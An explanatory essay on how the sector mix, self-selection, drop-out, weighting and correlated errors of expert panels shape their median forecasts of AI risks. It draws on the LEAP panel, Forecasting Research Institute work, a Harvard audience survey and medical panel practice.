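On a small panel the sum usually jumps past one half, and the median is the answer at which it does so. With ten industry members and five policy members, the sum is 2/3 × 3/5, or 40%, at an answer of 1%. At 2% it is 2/3 × 4/5, or 53%, so the median is 2%. The same calculation gives the median for any mix of the two sectors:

| Policy members' share of the panel | Median |
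|---|---|
| Below 17% | 1% |
| 17% to 37.5% | 2% |
| 37.5% to 62.5% | 3% |
| 62.5% to 83% | 5% |
| Above 83% | 8% |

The mix of sectors moves the median most when the sectors' answers fall on opposite sides of it, with few in between. If everyone from industry said 1% and everyone from policy said 10%, a panel of six industry members and five policy members would have a median of 1%. Replacing one industry member with a policy member would raise the median to 10%, but the mean would rise only from 5.1% to 5.9%.

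Real groups can be even further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A median of all 22 answers would mostly reflect which side had more members.

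### Where the mix is decided

An organiser first shapes the mix of sectors by choosing a sampling frame, the list of people to invite. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found computer scientists through citations and conference reviews, and economists through a research database and an existing panel. They drew industry experts from contributors to leading models and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, and policy experts from 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them. "Policy experts" in LEAP's results therefore mostly means researchers at think tanks, since none of these sources was a list of government officials or intelligence staff.

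People tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do, so LEAP asked each person to refer two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This is an easy and sensible precaution, and the referrals led to 172 more invitations. But referred candidates had to fit one of LEAP's existing categories or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for students), and few intelligence officers would meet either condition.

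Acceptance changed LEAP's mix much more. The table groups people by the list they came from and leaves out referrals.

| Community | People on the final list | Took part | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Industry supplied 41% of the names but 20% of the participants, even though the organisers had nearly tripled the industry list from its original 561. Company staff may have less time, or worry about what their employers would think. LEAP's fee of $2,000 for a year of surveys is probably also worth less to an engineer at a leading laboratory than to a think-tank researcher. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues got a much higher response rate, 32%, by inviting people through professional networks, but their group was narrower.

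The sharpest differences in LEAP cut across its four communities. Staff of top AI laboratories were 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. (The paper refers to ten such laboratories in one passage and twenty in another.) People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources where they will do the most good, were 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues deliberately defined such ties broadly, counting anyone whose employer had ever had funding ties to the movement and anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risks. So the 28% partly measures how many respondents already worked on the dangers of AI.

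The mix of sectors can also change as experts drop out. The number of experts completing a LEAP survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. Between the second and the third, it fell by 1.7% among economists and 7.2% among policy experts. These percentages represent only a handful of people, but if both rates persisted for ten more waves, 84% of the economists would remain and only 47% of the policy experts.

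Drop-out is especially misleading when an organiser wants to track changes over time. The European Central Bank regularly surveys professional forecasters about inflation, and many skip rounds or stop answering for long periods. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, warn that the usual ways of combining the forecasts can produce jumps caused by changes in who answered rather than by economic news. If the least worried members of an AI panel left, a newspaper might report that experts were growing more worried. The organiser can remove this error by comparing only the people who answered both rounds.

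Finally, the organiser has to classify people with two careers. LEAP uses the current employer, so a professor who now works at an AI company counts as industry. About 35 of the 76 people in its industry group arrived this way, through referrals or from other lists. The same rule would count someone who left an intelligence agency for a company last month as industry, even though much of what she knows comes from the agency. Reclassifying people can change a median that gives each sector equal weight, though not a simple median of all the answers. If the policy member who said 3% counted as industry instead, the invented panel's equally weighted median would rise from 3% to 4%.

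### What raking can correct

Pollsters often correct for uneven acceptance by raking, which means adjusting respondents' weights until the sample matches set totals. The organiser matches one characteristic at a time, then repeats the process because each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier matches. The following example applies LEAP's percentages to 100 respondents, so 8 work at top laboratories and 28 have ties to effective altruism. The overlap of four people is invented.

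1. The 8 laboratory employees should count as 18, so each gets a weight of 18/8, or 2.25. The other 92 should count as 82, so each gets 0.89.
2. The people with ties to effective altruism now count as about 30 (4 × 2.25 + 24 × 0.89). They should count as 14, so the organiser multiplies their weights by 0.46 and everyone else's by 1.24.
3. The laboratory employees now count as only 15, so the organiser repeats both steps until the two totals are right.

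Each of the four laboratory employees without ties to effective altruism counts as 3.3 people, and each of the 24 people with such ties who don't work at a top laboratory counts as 0.39. Uneven weights also make the result less precise. Dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights gives 76, so the 100 respondents give a result about as precise as 76 equally weighted ones would.

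LEAP reweights its experts by raking on these two characteristics and on experience, age, gender, continent and education, and gives its four communities equal weight. For the typical question in the first three waves, the reweighting didn't change the experts' median. The largest changes were a fall of 0.38 and a rise of 0.28 standard deviations of the experts' forecasts. Murphy and colleagues conclude that their headline results stand. This is good evidence that the surplus of people with ties to effective altruism did not drive LEAP's forecasts of AI progress.

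It is weaker evidence about rare events, because the standard deviation is a poor measure of how much their estimates change. On the invented panel of ten, the single answer of 20% helps raise the standard deviation to about 6 percentage points. The fall in the median from 3% to 2% is therefore only a sixth of a standard deviation, and the rise to 5% is a third. Both are smaller than the largest change in LEAP, but either would settle the minister's decision.

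LEAP's first three waves also didn't ask about catastrophes, a subject on which people who work on catastrophic risks are more likely to differ from others. Suppose people with ties to effective altruism typically gave answers ten times as high as everyone else's, and the answers within each group had a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Cutting their share from 28% to 14% would then lower a median of 1% to about 0.7%. That correction is noticeable but far smaller than the twelvefold difference that the assumed pace of AI progress made to the Forecasting Research Institute's median for a catastrophe by 2030.

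### What weighting cannot supply

If nobody on the panel has seen secret intelligence about plans to steal model weights, reweighting the answers cannot add that knowledge. LEAP's industry list included contributors to models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, but its survey weights adjust only for continent, so they also cannot correct for how much panelists know about China. An engineer in Bangalore counts towards the total for Asia just as one in Hangzhou does, although they may know very different things about the Chinese state.

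Raking also assumes that people who accept the invitation are like those with the same recorded characteristics who decline. The laboratory employees who joined LEAP may have been the ones most worried about their employer's products. If so, giving each of them more than double weight would bring the panel's mix of sectors closer to that of the invitation list but move its median further from the typical employee's view.

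An election pollster can take the targets from a census, but there is no census of experts on AI, let alone on the theft of model weights. LEAP's targets mostly describe its own first round of invitations, so they depend on choices such as the $500 million threshold. The organisers instead gave each of the four communities 25% of the weight, although industry made up 36% of those invitations and policy 16%. Equal weighting is reasonable, but keeping the original proportions would have been reasonable too.

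### An audience at Harvard

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 shows how strong self-selection can be. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 of the roughly 180 people there answered the same questions before and after the talk. Before it, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 40–60%. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%.

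Self-selection doesn't explain all of that gap. Respondents to the Harvard question were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from ranges instead of giving a number. AI had also advanced a great deal since 2023. Only 10 of the 89 respondents described their knowledge of the arguments as expert level, so this was not an expert panel.

A second question is easier to compare across groups because three surveys asked it in identical words. They asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Opinions may have changed between the surveys, but the gap of more than 50 points between the two Harvard groups is probably due in large part to who chose to attend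 the talk.

Weighting the audience by sector or by familiarity with the arguments would still have given a median near 50%. The 25 people from academia gave much the same answers as the 64 from elsewhere, and people who knew the arguments well started with much the same estimates as people who didn't. An invitation to join a panel on AI catastrophes may also attract worried people, so an organiser should describe the survey neutrally and perhaps mention the subject only after people have agreed to take part.

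The talk also raised the median answer to the 60–80% range. Among those who had known only a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This suggests that the background material organisers often give panellists before they answer will most affect the members with the least prior knowledge. Soares both gave the talk and was an author of the study, although the answers were anonymous.

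### A hundred panellists worth three

Even a panel with an ideal mix of sectors contains much less information than its size suggests if its members' errors are correlated, like those of the twenty analysts who were worth about two. The formula behind that result comes from the variance of the panel's average error. Suppose each of *n* panellists makes an error with variance *σ*², and any two panellists' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of *n* variances, each equal to *σ*², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *ρσ*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

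*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*.

For *k* independent panellists, the variance of the average error would be *σ*²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives

*k* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With 100 panellists and a correlation of 0.3, *k* is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. It would also be about 3.3 for a panel of 339, the size of LEAP's, because *k* cannot exceed 1/*ρ* however many people join.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out results of this kind for errors that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, but notes that agreement between experts varies a lot by field. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, earlier research found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts.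 At that level, asking every manager in a company would give the equivalent of fewer than two independent opinions.

Nobody knows how strongly panellists' errors are correlated in forecasts of AI catastrophes, because measuring errors requires outcomes. An organiser could get a rough idea from near-term questions by counting how often two panellists err on the same side. If their errors follow a bell curve and each is equally likely to be too high or too low, a correlation of 0.3 means they err on the same side about 60% of the time. That is close to the 50% expected by chance, so the organiser could easily miss a correlation large enough to make a panel of 100 only about as informative as three independent forecasters.

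Recruiting from several sectors helps if panellists' errors are more alike within a sector than between sectors. Suppose the correlation between two panellists' errors is 0.5 within a sector and 0.1 between sectors. A hundred people from one sector are equivalent to 2.0 independent panellists, while five from each of two sectors are equivalent to 2.9, and five from each of four sectors to 4.4. So an organiser with a small budget should generally recruit from another sector before adding more people from the first.

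### Remedies

The table shows the results of applying five remedies to the version of the invented panel with ten industry members and five policy members. That version's uncorrected median is 2%.

| Remedy | What the organiser publishes |
|---|---|
| Quota of five people per sector | 3% |
| Equal weight for each sector | 3% |
| Results by sector | Industry 1%, policy 8% |
| Range over plausible mixes | 2% to 5% |
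| Disclosure of interests and funders | 2%, with a list of each panellist's interests |

Medical panels have long used quotas. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes RAND's panels of nine, which have five academics and four practising clinicians to stop any one specialty from dominating. *Evaluating the Quality of Colorectal Cancer Care* describes a German panel that chose 14 members from 77 applicants, mainly by discipline, and drew lots between equally qualified candidates. Drawing lots is a good idea because it stops an organiser from choosing the candidate whose views she prefers. But no radiation oncologist applied, so a professional society had to nominate one as an adviser. An organiser who reserves seats for intelligence officials may also find that none apply.

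*Prioritisation of quality indicators for elective perioperative care* says that a mixed panel may find it harder to agree, but that people may accept its results more readily. The difficulty in agreeing hardly matters when the panel is estimating a probability, since the organiser can publish the disagreement.

Giving each sector equal weight lets the organiser keep all fifteen people, but the result depends on how she divides the sectors. Suppose she splits policy into officials and think-tank analysts, and both groups give the same spread of answers as the original policy members. Industry's weight falls from a half to a third, and the median rises from 3% to 5%. She should therefore fix the list of sectors before seeing any answers. Even then, if the policy members' answers are higher because they have real evidence of a planned theft, giving them half the weight dilutes that evidence.

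For some questions, choosing people for what they know makes more sense than balancing sectors. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a team member says the institute tends to study risks in separate projects so that it can bring in people who know each risk well. For the theft of model weights, that would mean starting from lists of security engineers and counter-intelligence staff rather than from citation counts.

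Results by sector are the most informative addition. In the invented panel, they show that the typical industry member says 1% and the typical policy member says 8%. They also show that the pooled median of 3% has little support, since it is the highest answer from industry and the lowest from policy. The organiser should also publish the number of people in each sector, because a median of five answers can easily move when one person joins. If a sector has only two or three members, publishing its median could reveal what they said.

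Recalculating the result for a range of plausible mixes shows whether the imbalance matters. The organiser could vary the policy sector's share from one third to two thirds, which gives a probability of 2% to 5%. She should choose those limits in advance because the range depends on them. Varying the share from 10% to 90% would widen it to 1% to 8%. The range covers only the effect of the mix, not the effect of people missing from the sampling frame or of mistakes that everyone on the panel shares.

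Disclosure lets readers recalculate the median, though it doesn't change the reported figure. Suppose the policy members who said 8%, 10% and 20% all work for organisations with the same funder. On the panel of five and five, leaving them out lowers the median from 3% to 2%. That would show how much the median depends on their answers, but it wouldn't prove that the funder influenced them. A general statement is less useful because readers can't tell which answers to leave out. Saeri and colleagues, for example, report no competing interests in their core team, and add that some panellists who became contributing authors may hold positions in organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI.

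Organisers often leave out basic information about their panels. *Planning and Reporting Effective Web-Based RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Panels* reviewed 12 studies that used online medical panels and found that five didn't report how they had recruited their members. For each sector, an organiser should at least publish how many people were on the sampling frame, how many accepted and how many finished.

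For the invented panel, the organiser could publish 3% as the equally weighted median, with 1% for industry, 8% for policy and a range of 2% to 5% over the plausible mixes. That range includes 3%, the point at which the minister's programme becomes worth buying, so before spending £300 million she would learn more by asking the two groups why they differ than by adding members to either.
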